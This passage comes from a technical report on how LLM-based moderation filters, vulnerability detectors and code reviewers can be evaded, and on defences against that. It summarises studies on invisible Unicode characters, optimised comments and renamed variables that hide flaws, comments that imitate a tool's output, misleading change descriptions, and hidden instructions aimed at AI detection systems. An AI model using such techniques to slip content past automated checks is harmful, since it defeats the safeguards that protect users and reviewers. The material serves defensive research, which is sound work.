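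Individual decisions changed much more than these averages suggest. Only 75.7% of the decisions that were correct for the original text stayed correct. If a model labelled 60% of the originals correctly, losing 24.3% of those decisions would lower its accuracy by 14.6 points. For the net fall to be 5 points, it would have to gain back 9.6 points by correcting earlier mistakes.

Some of the lost decisions would make no difference to a filter, because a switch from "hostile" to "abusive" counts as an error even though both labels mean the message is harmful. Many messages were also hard to classify, and borderline cases flip easily. Agreement between the human annotators, before they reconciled their labels, had a kappa of only 0.33. A few flips may be run-to-run noise, although the researchers used settings that reduce it where the models supported them.

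Wang and colleagues also found that altering only the words that made a message harmful, such as an insult or a threat, was more effective than altering only the surrounding text. Altering both was most effective. An attacker who can make only a few edits would do best to alter the harmful words.

Attackers can also change a message's spacing and layout instead of its characters. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) report in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that thirteen moderation systems detected fewer than 1% of these harmful messages, while people recognised them more than 86% of the time.

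### Invisible characters in phishing email

Spammers have long hidden text in email to break up words that filters look for. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) gives the example of splitting the word "password" with random text in a font of size zero. The recipient sees an ordinary warning about an expired password, but a filter that searches for the exact phrase does not find it. Barracuda, which sells email security, adds that hidden text can change how a language model judges an email's intent.

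In 2026 a large phishing campaign used invisible Unicode tag characters, which researchers had previously used to hide instructions for AI models. Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling* (September 2026) reports that the senders put a single tag character inside words such as "funding" in emails offering business loans. The sampled messages contained no hidden instructions. Microsoft found the campaign with a search rule it had written to detect prompt injection in email.

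This rule matched about 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million on February 9. Microsoft's chart also shows low numbers throughout the preceding week, so the weekend alone does not explain the jump, although February 8 was a Sunday and the campaign later almost stopped at weekends. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on February 26. Heavy use of the characters ended after May 15, but the wider phishing campaign, which had begun before the senders started using them, continued.

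These counts are of emails that contained the characters, not emails that evaded a filter. Microsoft reports that other layers of its protection, such as sender and link reputation checks and machine-learning classifiers, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. At 1.3 million messages a day, the remainder could be nearly 13,000, and the post does not give the number that reached an inbox. It also gives no detection rate for the same emails without the invisible characters, so the effect of adding them is unknown.

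The campaign evidently targeted keyword rules that search for exact strings such as "funding". Microsoft suggests that machine-learning filters were the more valuable target, but it says only that the invisible characters might affect them and reports no test. The post does not identify any filter of either type that the campaign defeated. It is therefore evidence that criminals use invisible characters on a large scale, but not that they have fooled a language model with them.

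The characters can also help reveal an attack. Cisco's security research group, Talos, finds hidden content far more often in spam and other malicious email than in legitimate messages. But a rule that flags every tag character produces false positives. The first version of Microsoft's rule kept matching harmless emails containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales.

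## Vulnerability detectors and code reviewers

Source code allows a stricter test than prose, because the rules of the programming language determine which edits can affect what a program does. A detector that finds a security flaw should still find it after an edit that leaves the flaw in place.

### Edits that leave a flaw in place

This C function returns the last number in a list:

```c
int last_reading(int *readings, int count) {
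    return readings[count - 1];
}
```

If the list is empty, `count` is 0 and the function reads the memory just before the list, which may crash the program or expose unrelated data. The next version has the same flaw:

```c
/* Used by the weekly report. */
int last_reading(int *a, int n) {
    if (0) { n = 5; }
    return a[n - 1];
}
```

The compiler discards the comment, and the new variable names don't affect the result. The program never runs the assignment after `if (0)`, because that condition is always false. A detector should therefore give both versions the same verdict.

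Renaming is the riskiest of these edits because a new name can clash with one the program already uses. Testers therefore have to confirm that the altered program still compiles and contains the flaw.

### Five variants of 5,000 flawed functions

*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) reports this kind of test on 5,000 C and C++ functions that three public datasets list as vulnerable. Six models labelled each function vulnerable or benign. Two were commercial: GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-5-mini (August 2025 version). The other four have published weights: Llama3.1-8B, StarCoder2-15B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeAstra, a 7-billion-parameter model that specialises in finding vulnerabilities.

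The researchers made five variants of each function by inserting a short string where it should not change what the program does. They used the string as a variable's new name or put it in a comment, an unreachable branch, a block that the compiler skips, or the name of an unused macro (a shorthand that has no effect until the program uses it). They searched for strings that pushed the verdict towards "benign", using the weights of a seventh model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and ten sample functions, then reused those strings on every function and model. The main results therefore apply to an attacker who prepares the strings on a similar model and can't inspect the tool's internals.

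Their summary measure is complete resistance, which here means the share of the flaws a model caught in the original code that it also catches in all five variants. Adding a variant can lower this share but never raise it, so results from tests with different variants are not comparable.

The table also includes the share of 500 harmless functions that each model flagged before any edit. All figures are percentages.

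| Model | Flaws flagged in the original code | Harmless functions flagged | Caught flaws missed in at least one variant | Complete resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 31.0 | 16.8 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| CodeAstra | 69.1 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0 | Not reported | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4 | 11.0 | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 36.2 | 87.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 54.4 | 44.0 | 56.0 |

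GPT-4o flagged 2,300 of the 5,000 original functions, but only about 300 of those in all five variants. GPT-5-mini flagged 3,681 of the originals, and about 2,060 of those in all five variants.

An attacker reaches the 87% figure for GPT-4o only by trying variants until one works. With a single variant, models often missed a much lower percentage of the flaws they had first caught, as the next table shows.

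| Model | Renamed variable | Comment | Skipped block | Unused macro | Unreachable branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 34.7 | 64.5 | 99.0 | 96.3 | 59.8 |
| CodeAstra | 4.7 | 78.6 | 42.6 | 75.5 | 72.1 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 86.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.9 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 65.5 | 71.6 | 42.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.6 | 18.3 | 28.1 | 21.6 | 17.6 |

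The choice of variants can greatly change a model's measured resistance. StarCoder2-15B's complete resistance was 12.3% across all five variants, but it would have been 93% or more without the macro variant, because the other four together hid at most 7.1% of the flaws it had caught.

GPT-5-mini's complete resistance was 56%. It would have been about 34% if each variant had hidden flaws independently of the others, but the variants tended to hide flaws in the same functions.

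### Random text and chosen text

Much of the effect came from the choice of text. When Sun and colleagues filled the comment with random tokens of the same length, the model missed 13.2% of the flaws it had caught before, compared with 91.5% for the optimised string. They don't name the model, but 91.5% matches only their result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

Optimising variable names on another model helped much less. Random names hid 7 to 30% of caught flaws, depending on the model, and these optimised names hid 1 to 35%. Optimising the names on the target model itself raised the share hidden from 26.9% to 92.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 4.7% to 85.4% for CodeAstra. With access to the weights, the researchers could hide all but 4 of the 3,454 flaws that CodeAstra had caught.

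Access to the weights did not always help. Comments optimised directly on Llama3.1-8B hid 42.0% of the flaws that model had caught, fewer than the 64.5% hidden by the comment prepared on the Qwen model. The researchers suggest that the search sometimes gets stuck on a poor solution. A tester who tries only the attack that should be strongest in theory may therefore overestimate a tool's resistance. Moving the comment within the input also changed the rate for Llama3.1-8B from 23% to 75%.

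GPT-5-mini resisted much better than the other models. The researchers checked whether the Qwen model was too small to produce text that worked on GPT-5-mini by trying names optimised on the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The share of hidden flaws rose only from 10.6% to 13.4%. This makes it more likely that GPT-5-mini is really robust, but both source models belong to the same family, and the check covered only renaming. Nobody outside OpenAI can optimise text on GPT-5-mini's own weights, so 56% is best treated as an upper limit on its resistance to a better-equipped attacker.

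### Finding flaws or flagging everything

The detectors also flagged many harmless functions, which changes what these results mean. CodeAstra flagged 69.1% of the vulnerable functions and 70.0% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts on the original code did not distinguish the two groups. GPT-4o flagged 46.0% of the vulnerable functions and 36.2% of the harmless ones. GPT-5-mini had a wider gap but still flagged more than half of the harmless functions. Sun and colleagues question whether GPT-5-mini or CodeAstra is fit to approve code on its own, even when there is no attacker.

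If a model calls most functions vulnerable, many of its correct verdicts are lucky. A later flip to "benign" shows that irrelevant text can change the label, but not that the model had detected the flaw and then missed it. StarCoder2-15B is the extreme case because it flagged 99% of the vulnerable functions and the study reports no false-positive rate for it. Complete resistance should be reported with a false-positive rate, because a program that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100% and have no practical value.

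The researchers also tested the edits on harmless code. Every function that a model had correctly labelled benign kept that label in all variants, which they take as evidence that the edits specifically hide flaws. But edits that push any function towards "benign" would give the same result. A more informative test, which the study does not report, would apply the edits to harmless functions that a model had wrongly flagged. If the edits made the model label these benign too, they would be changing the label whether or not the code had a flaw.

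Some of the functions may also be mislabelled. BigVul and DiverseVul, two of the three datasets, supplied 2,000 of the 5,000 functions, and the paper acknowledges that both contain labelling errors. If a function is actually harmless, a flip from "vulnerable" to "benign" corrects a mistake.

The evidence that the flaws survived the edits is good but incomplete. A syntax checker compared all the functions before and after the edits, and a compiler checked 1,434 that could compile outside their original projects. All of those still compiled after the changes to comments, macros, skipped blocks and unreachable branches. After renaming, 90.9% still compiled, and the study counted the failures as unsuccessful attacks. Nobody ran the programs, because the datasets contain single functions without the surrounding code. The lack of such a test matters most for renaming, since a program never executes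 the text that the other four edits add.

Run-to-run noise may account for some of GPT-5-mini's misses. The researchers could not switch off random sampling through its interface, and complete resistance gives the verdict on each flaw five chances to change. If the model hypothetically changed its verdict on identical code 5% of the time, and repeats were independent, it would miss about 23% of the flaws it had caught at least once in five repeats. GPT-4o ran with the least random setting available, and a second test with more randomness gave almost the same total, 85.2% instead of 87.0%.

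### When an edit improves detection

Small input changes can also lead a model to catch flaws it had missed. When Sun and colleagues deleted the ordinary comments and preprocessor lines from the original functions, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B caught 5.2% more flaws and flagged fewer harmless functions, 48 instead of 55 out of 500. Llama3.1-8B caught 8.6% more flaws, but it also flagged more harmless functions by a similar proportion, 90 instead of 84. Qwen may have become slightly better at telling flawed code from harmless code, while Llama mostly became more likely to flag any code.

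Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, found improvements alongside losses in a much broader set of edits. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it is hard to understand but does the same thing. Companies use it to protect their code from copying, and criminals use it to disguise malware. The study covers 19 techniques in three classes:

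- Layout changes affect names, comments, spacing and the choice of equivalent language constructs, such as one type of loop instead of another.
- Data-flow changes affect how the program stores values, for example by replacing a constant with a calculation that produces it.
- Control-flow changes affect the order and structure of the steps, for example by adding branches that never run.

The researchers applied these techniques to programs in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts. They tested 15 models from the DeepSeek, OpenAI, Qwen and LLaMA families, with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, and two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Codex. Because a model can call a function vulnerable for the wrong reason, they used a four-level scale rather than a yes-or-no score. The scale also reflects whether the model identified the type and location of the flaw.

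Two techniques did the most damage. One mixes programming languages within a program, for instance by writing part of a C function in assembly, the processor's low-level language. The other, virtualisation, translates the code into instructions for a custom interpreter that comes with the program. Both preserve the program's behaviour, but they are large changes by the other standards in this report, because a human reviewer would notice them immediately and might struggle to follow the resulting code.

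Some other rewrites improved detection, which Li and colleagues attribute to the removal of misleading surface cues. In an invented example, a model may miss a flaw in a function called `safe_copy` because the name makes it look harmless, then notice the flaw once the name is meaningless. The new verdict is better, but the change still means that the original one depended on a name. The model may also just be treating strange-looking code as suspicious. Applying the same rewrite to harmless code can separate these explanations.

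Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were noticeably unstable. Larger models were more stable, although further increases in size helped less and less. Reasoning models did better than others on the original code but were more sensitive to obfuscation. The two coding agents found more flaws than the models on their own, but their results also improved in some cases and worsened in others. Results varied most for pointer errors, access control flaws and reentrancy, a flaw in which a contract can be called again before it has finished updating its records.

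An LLM rewrote the programs in all four languages, which makes the method consistent. But unlike inserting a comment, having a model rewrite a whole program could accidentally remove the flaw, and a "benign" verdict would then be correct.

### Accuracy and robustness

If reasoning models do better on ordinary code and worse on obfuscated code, the most accurate tool may not be the most robust. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy and robustness directly in *SoK*, a survey of security problems in AI tools for code. They tested Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025 version), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o (November 2024 version), o3 (April 2025 version) and UniXcoder, an older, smaller code model that they trained specifically to find vulnerabilities.

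UniXcoder had an F1 of about 0.85 on unaltered C and C++ functions, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the six LLMs. But UniXcoder had the advantage of being trained on examples from the same dataset as the test, while the LLMs received only a written instruction.

The researchers then applied six types of edit from earlier work and measured the relative change in accuracy. GPT-4o changed least, by about 4.4% on average, followed by UniXcoder at 6.1%. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed most, by about 19% each. A relative fall of 19% would reduce an accuracy of 60% to about 49%. Renaming and fake sanitisation, which makes the code appear to clean its input when it does not, worked against all the models.

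One type of edit pushed Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini towards "vulnerable" and the other models towards "benign". The same change could therefore cause many false alarms in one product and make another miss attacks.

Wu and colleagues' data support the claim that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness, but not their stronger conclusion that accuracy and robustness are largely unrelated. The six LLMs had F1 scores within 0.05 of each other, too narrow a range to reveal a relationship, and the only model with a much higher F1 was also one of the two most stable.

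GPT-4o ranked first in the *SoK* experiment but had a complete resistance of 13% in the study by Sun and colleagues, which measured something different. The *SoK* experiment averaged the change in accuracy over published types of edit, so flips in opposite directions could cancel out. Under the four edits tested in both languages, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 6.3% in C and rose by 6.7% in C++. Sun and colleagues used text optimised to cause misses, and counted a flaw as lost if any of five variants hid it. The two studies also used different versions of GPT-4o.

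### Comments that claim the code is safe

The optimised strings are gibberish to a person, but a comment can also make a readable claim. Suppose the comment in the earlier example said that the list is never empty. If that were true, the missing check would do no harm, and an honest developer might well write such a comment to explain why the check is missing. A detector that receives only this function can't verify the claim. The comment doesn't change the compiled program, but unlike random text, its claim is relevant to the verdict. The question is how much weight a tool should give to a statement that the attacker may have written.

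*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that misleading comments had little overall effect. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known flaw, and tested eight models on them in February 2026. In the main comparison, each model reviewed the programs once without comments and once with comments claiming, for example, that a security team had approved the code. The last two columns count individual programs.

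| Model | Flaws found without comments (%) | Flaws found with misleading comments (%) | Found before, missed after | Missed before, found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0 | 91.9 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.9 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0 | 93.0 | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1 | 92.0 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0 | 71.0 | 12 | 11 |
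| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0 | 72.0 | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0 | 58.0 | 12 | 17 |

None of the differences in detection rate was statistically significant. Thornton used McNemar's test, which compares the number of flaws lost with the number gained. If the comments made no difference on average, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Sonar Pro lost five and gained two, and seven coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. (Only 75 programs had valid results for Sonar Pro, because its service often returned errors.)

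More elaborate comments, with invented review records or references to real security standards, did no better. Thornton tested these on 30 of the programs, and at first they seemed to improve detection. But those 30 programs were easier than the rest, and most of the improvement disappeared when he compared results on the same 30 with and without the comments.

The result is reassuring about the commercial models, which lost only 14 findings in total. Claude Opus 4.6 lost one of its 95. The choice of model mattered much more than the comments. Some flaws, such as race conditions, where the outcome depends on the exact timing of events, were hard to find with or without the comments.

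The averages for the three models with published weights hardly moved, but Llama 3.3 70B missed 12 of the 72 flaws it had found before, an attack success rate of 17%. The rate was 14% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 23% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. McNemar's test can't detect these losses because the models also gained about as many findings as they lost. Thornton reports 28 individual misses that the comments caused, but this number covers only the commercial models, under three different instructions, and excludes the 34 findings that the other three models lost.

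Some of these losses may be noise. The models ran with a small amount of random sampling, and the study tested each model only once on each version, so it can't separate the effect of a comment from normal variation. Repeated runs matter because a comment's effect can vary between them. According to *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), a planted comment made the code-auditing tool RepoAudit drop a real finding in one of three runs.

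The scoring may also have hidden a few misses. It counted a flaw as found if the answer contained a keyword for that type of flaw. A misleading comment may name the flaw it denies, so a model that just repeated the comment could receive credit. Thornton checked 14 answers to the elaborate comments and found one such case. He did not measure false positives, so a model that reported many possible flaws in every program would have scored well.

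The test was also too small to rule out modest effects. Even a loss of five findings with no gains would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.06). Thornton contrasts his result with *CodeCrash*, a 2025 study in which misleading comments, names and documentation lowered performance at reasoning about code by 23.2% on average. He suggests that known vulnerability patterns may be easier to recognise than the answers to open-ended questions about a program.

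The main limitation is that Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not adapt them to the models. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) report that comments adapted to each detector hid 91 to 100% of the flaws that four detectors had caught, compared with 3 to 17% for one fixed comment. The detectors used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or small open models, and the attacker could query them repeatedly and read their explanations. The detector that fared worst has several GPT-4o agents debate each finding, one of which is assigned to defend the code.

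Fixed comments hid 3 to 17% of the flaws otherwise caught in this study and 1 to 23% in Thornton's, so the results agree fairly well despite the different languages and models. In Sun and colleagues' study, random text in comments hid 13.2%. Success rates are high only when somebody searches for text that works against a particular model or a similar one. Thornton's commercial models are newer than those in *ALIBI*, but his fixed comments don't show how they would respond to such a search.

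### The software around the model

Code reviewers also read text outside the code, such as the developer's description of a change. According to *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), misleading descriptions of dangerous changes succeeded in 35% of cases against GitHub Copilot and 88% against Claude Code. A test that alters only the source file would miss this weakness.

Attackers can also exploit the format of the model's answer. Sun and colleagues found that a comment imitating the tool's own output hid 55 to 99% of the flaws that the model otherwise caught, depending on the model. They didn't count this result when assessing complete resistance because the attack exploits how the model fills in an answer rather than how it understands code, though an operator would miss the flaw either way. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* compares Thornton's study with another and similarly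 concludes that text aimed at the output format had more effect than text arguing that the code was safe. It notes that the two studies used different languages, models and benchmarks.

To save time, some review tools also follow fixed rules that drop a finding or skip a whole file when the code contains a certain marker, such as one that labels it as automatically generated. A small edit that adds such a marker can suppress a finding without affecting the model, so a tester who sends the code straight to the model will miss the problem.

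Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its platform containing hidden instructions meant to manipulate its detection systems. Its researchers then tested seven AI models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts, in 18,400 requests. According to SecurityBrief Asia's *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* (2026), success depended less on blunt commands than on factors such as the ratio of deceptive comments to code. Success rates may differ for vulnerability detectors, which look for mistakes in otherwise legitimate programs.

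## What defences fix and what they leave open

An operator can clean an input before the model reads it, train the model to ignore irrelevant changes, compare the model's verdicts on several altered copies of the input, or add checks that don't use a language model. Each approach handles some small changes and misses others, and most can also worsen results on ordinary inputs.

### Converting equivalent text to one form

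Canonicalisation converts inputs that look or behave alike to one standard form before the model receives them. If an original message and its altered version become the same string, the model receives the same tokens and, apart from run-to-run noise, gives the same verdict, however carefully an attacker chose the change. It gives no protection against changes that the conversion does not remove.

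For text, the conversion often starts with NFKC, a Unicode normalisation form that replaces characters with any plainer equivalents that Unicode lists, then merges letters and separate accents into single characters. For example, it turns the wide "ｐ" of East Asian typography into an ordinary "p". The software can then delete invisible characters and replace look-alike letters, using the list that accompanies the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2026).

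The table follows a username that a reader would probably take for "paypal1".

| Step | Characters in the string afterwards |
|---|---|
| Stored text | wide p, Cyrillic а, y, zero-width space, p, a, l, 1 |
| NFKC | p, Cyrillic а, y, zero-width space, p, a, l, 1 |
| Removing invisible characters | p, Cyrillic а, y, p, a, l, 1 |
| Mapping look-alikes | p, a, y, p, a, l, l |

NFKC does not change the Cyrillic letter because Unicode treats it as a letter of another alphabet, not as a variant of the Latin "a". It also keeps the zero-width space, so a product that applies only NFKC is still exposed to most of the imperceptible changes described earlier.

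In the last step, the digit 1 became the letter "l". This is deliberate, because the standard's mapping is meant for comparing strings. It converts each string to a "skeleton", and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. The official procedure uses a different normalisation form and first puts the characters in display order to handle direction controls. The Unicode Consortium warns that skeletons are not for display and can change between versions of Unicode.

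Skeletons are a poor input for an LLM too, because they introduce new perturbations, such as changing "account 1234" to "account l234". They suit narrow checks, such as whether a message contains a look-alike of "paypal". For text that a model will read, replacing only the foreign letters in words that mix alphabets is safer. The standard includes a test for such mixtures, which detects "pаypal" with one Cyrillic letter but misses "ѕсоре", which is entirely Cyrillic. Converting every Cyrillic look-alike would catch that word too, but it would also turn the Russian word "сор" ("litter") into "cop".

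### What cleaning can break

NFKC can change the meaning of a text. In an example from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020), "i⁹" becomes "i9", and the same rule turns 2⁹ (512) into 29. The Unicode Consortium therefore considers NFKC most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers (e.g. usernames and domain names).

Deleting every invisible character also damages legitimate text, as Graves pointed out. One Persian word means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner in the middle and "names of" without it. The Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs a zero-width joiner to display correctly. Removing the joiner splits the woman astronaut emoji into a woman and a rocket, and removing the tag characters turns the flag of Scotland emoji into a plain black flag.

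The Unicode Consortium recommends that systems which accept joiners in identifiers allow them only between letters where they normally affect the display. A filter could apply the same rule to messages, but it would still let through some joiners that make no visible difference. In Tamil, for example, only one sequence needs a joiner, and most of the others that the rule permits look the same with or without one.

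Deleting direction controls can leave the model with different text from what the reader saw. For example, if a file stores "4321" with direction controls that display it as "1234", deleting the controls leaves the model with "4321". The software has to put the digits in display order or reject the message. The backspace character needs a separate rule because it is not on Unicode's list of ignorable characters.

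The operator must also decide which program receives the cleaned text. If a filter deletes tag characters only from its own copy, an AI agent that receives the original may still decode the hidden instruction. Forwarding the cleaned text to the agent prevents this. If the agent needs the original characters, the filter should check both versions, and the number of deleted characters can serve as a warning sign.

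### Reducing code to the relevant parts

Canonicalisation can go further in code, because a parser can identify comments and track which names refer to the same variable. In the two versions of `last_reading` from the previous section, a program could delete the comment, drop the assignment after `if (0)` and rename the variables in order of appearance. The two versions would then be identical, so a detector would have no basis for treating them differently.

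The protection is incomplete. An attacker can replace `if (0)` with a condition that is always false but hard to work out, and no algorithm can recognise every such condition. The attacker can also move text banned from comments into a string that the program prints. Replacing names with standard ones also removes useful clues, such as a variable called `password`. This loss may do little harm, though. In the study by Sun and colleagues, one model found slightly more flaws and raised fewer false alarms after the researchers deleted ordinary comments and preprocessor lines.

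A more drastic method, program slicing, keeps only the statements that bear on a possible flaw. Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, used it to build a detector for memory errors in C and C++:

1. A fine-tuned language model reads the code and writes a search query.
2. Joern, a program-analysis tool, runs the query on a graph of the program's structure, order of execution and data flow. The result is a set of paths, such as one from an unchecked length to a memory operation.
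3. The software keeps those paths, the variables on the same lines and any code that influences them.
4. Another fine-tuned model labels what remains as vulnerable or safe.

The method cut one flawed function from 85 lines to 18, and average reductions on the four datasets ranged from 68% to 91%. Without slicing, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 67.6% on one dataset, from 72.5% to 48.8% on another and from 60.2% to 50.8% on a third. This comparison overstates the benefit of slicing, because the labelling model had been trained on slices and not on whole functions.

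The robustness test used four edits. Removing comments had no effect because the slices contain none. The table gives the percentage of flaws caught under the other three.

| Dataset | No edit | Parameters renamed | Unexecuted code added | Code moved to a separate function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI (programs written by LLMs) | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| PrimeVul (real code) | 45.0 | 47.5 | 32.5 | 67.5 |
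| SVEN (real code, not used in training) | 95.3 | 69.8 | 62.8 | 86.8 |

Lekssays and colleagues describe the system as robust, which fits the FormAI results but not those on SVEN. On SVEN, the detector caught a third fewer flaws when unexecuted code was added, yet its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.2%. The precision figures imply that accuracy rose because the detector wrongly flagged fewer harmless functions, about three quarters of them before the edit and just over a third afterwards. The PrimeVul test had only 40 flawed functions, so the drop from 45.0% to 32.5% in the share caught amounts to five functions.

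Slicing should remove unexecuted code, so the large effect of such code on SVEN is surprising. The researchers describe applying the edits to the slices, which probably explains the effect. If so, the table shows how the labelling model reacts to edited slices but does not test the slicing step.

A better test would edit the original source and run the whole system, which would also test the model that writes the queries. That model reads the code before the reduction and could be misled by a comment. If its query selects the wrong code, the reduction may remove the flaw before the labelling model receives the code. Queries already go wrong without an attacker. Three security experts reviewed the queries for 25 misclassified samples and found that 40% targeted a different type of flaw and 32% missed necessary context.

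### Comparing stored text with displayed text

Software can check whether a web page or document gives the reader and the model the same text. It renders the page as an image, extracts the visible words with optical character recognition (OCR), and compares them with the words in the file. Words that appear only in the file may be hidden instructions, such as the white, size-one text in the shared document described earlier. Words that appear only in the image suggest a deceptive font. On LayerX's test page, the comparison should reveal both the hidden fan fiction and the displayed command that the assistants could not read.

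A mismatch is weak evidence by itself, because legitimate pages also contain hidden text, such as closed menus and image descriptions for screen readers. OCR also makes mistakes, so the software has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can try to stay within that tolerance. Look-alike letters can pass unnoticed if the OCR program reads a Cyrillic "а" as a Latin one and the comparison treats the two as equal. A page can also show the checking software different content from what it shows a visitor.

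The operator can avoid some of these judgements by giving the model only the text that OCR extracts from the image of the page. This keeps hidden instructions from reaching the model, but OCR introduces errors and rendering every page takes time. It also doesn't stop visible attacks. The model would still receive the command on LayerX's page and have to recognise that the command is dangerous.

### Training the model to ignore changes

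Developers can add altered examples to the training data with their original labels, so that a phishing email with typos is still labelled as phishing. But the model may learn only the alterations it was shown, much as the extra harmless prompts in PIDS-Bench hardly helped with prompts from other sources.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), compared several ways to make models less sensitive to wording, using two small models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, and two with 8 billion. Sadrieh trained the models on up to 48 sets of questions and other language tasks, most with several human-written wordings. The main evaluation used 11 sets that were not in the training data.

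Each wording of a training example produces its own gradient, which gives an adjustment for every weight. In the 1-billion-parameter model, at least two wordings gave opposite adjustments for 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. Prompt-TIES, one of Sadrieh's two new methods, discards the smallest fifth of the adjustments in each gradient. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three wordings give adjustments of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.5, the ordinary average is +0.13, while Prompt-TIES gives +0.45.

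To measure sensitivity, Sadrieh calculated how much the score for a single question varies between wordings:

v = (1/k) × Σ (sₗ − s̄)²,

where k is the number of wordings, sₗ is the score with wording l, and s̄ is the average score for that question. If an answer is simply right or wrong, a question that the model gets right under half of the wordings has a v of 0.25, and one it gets right under nine out of ten has a v of 0.09. The final figure is the average over all questions that the model could answer under at least one wording.

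The new methods roughly halved this figure in the two small models, to about 0.06. The advantage disappeared in the larger models, which were already steadier, with best values below 0.03. Sadrieh attributes the difference to the larger models' training technique, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The experiment can't confirm this, because model size and training technique changed together.

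A simpler method, which mixed all the wordings at random during training, gave the highest average score on three of the four models but did not reliably make answers more consistent. Another method penalised models for giving different outputs to equivalent prompts. It made the Llama models more consistent on familiar tasks but not on new ones. Across all methods, the gap between the best and worst wordings remained between 34% and 57% of average performance, depending on the model.

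A model can also become consistently wrong. Sadrieh examined six difficult questions on which an ordinary model's answers varied widely. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong. Such failures can improve the sensitivity score, because a question that goes from sometimes right to always wrong drops out of the average, and its high variation is no longer counted. The equivalent in a security tool would be a threat that it used to catch in some forms and now misses in all of them.

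Sadrieh's thesis supports only the claim that training can make small models less sensitive to non-adversarial rewording, because Sadrieh did not test typos, attackers or security tasks. The method needs enough memory for a separate gradient for each wording.

### Voting over several copies

An operator who can't retrain the model can query it with several altered copies of an input and combine the answers. Robey and colleagues introduced the best-known version, SmoothLLM, in 2023 to protect chatbots from jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules. SmoothLLM changes random characters in each copy, checks which responses comply with the harmful request, and returns a response that agrees with the majority.

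SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of the gibberish passages that greedy coordinate gradient finds to below 1% on several models. These passages depend on exact tokens, so a few random changes usually disable them. Later tests, including the JailbreakBench comparison in 2024, found it much less effective against persuasive requests in ordinary language, which keep their meaning despite a few typos.

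The benefit of voting depends on whether the copies fail independently. Suppose each of N copies of a threat, where N is odd, has a probability p of getting the wrong verdict. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

P(wrong) = Σ C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N.

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k copies fail. With five copies and p = 0.2, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time.

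In practice, the same model judges every copy, so a threat it misses in one copy is likely to be missed in others. Suppose the model misses 10% of threats in every copy, and has an independent one-in-nine chance of missing each of the others in any given copy. A single copy still misses 20% of threats on average, but a majority vote of five copies now misses about 11%. If all the errors coincide, voting doesn't help. Voting makes results worse for a threat that the model misses more often than not. If the chance of missing it is 60% in each of five independent copies, the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

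A security tool could instead flag an input if any copy looks dangerous. In the example with independent errors, this would reduce missed threats from 20% to 0.03%. But if each copy of a harmless message has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 9.6% of harmless messages would trigger one. Using models with different tokenizers and training data may reduce shared errors more than giving one model more copies.

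Sadrieh notes in a review of such methods that every extra copy needs another run of the model, and that the model's sensitivity returns when the operator stops using the method. The alterations must also suit the input. Random character changes stop most programs from compiling, so a code scanner would have to vote over versions of the program with different names or formatting. Small models may misread even harmless text after random character changes.

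### Checks that do not use a language model

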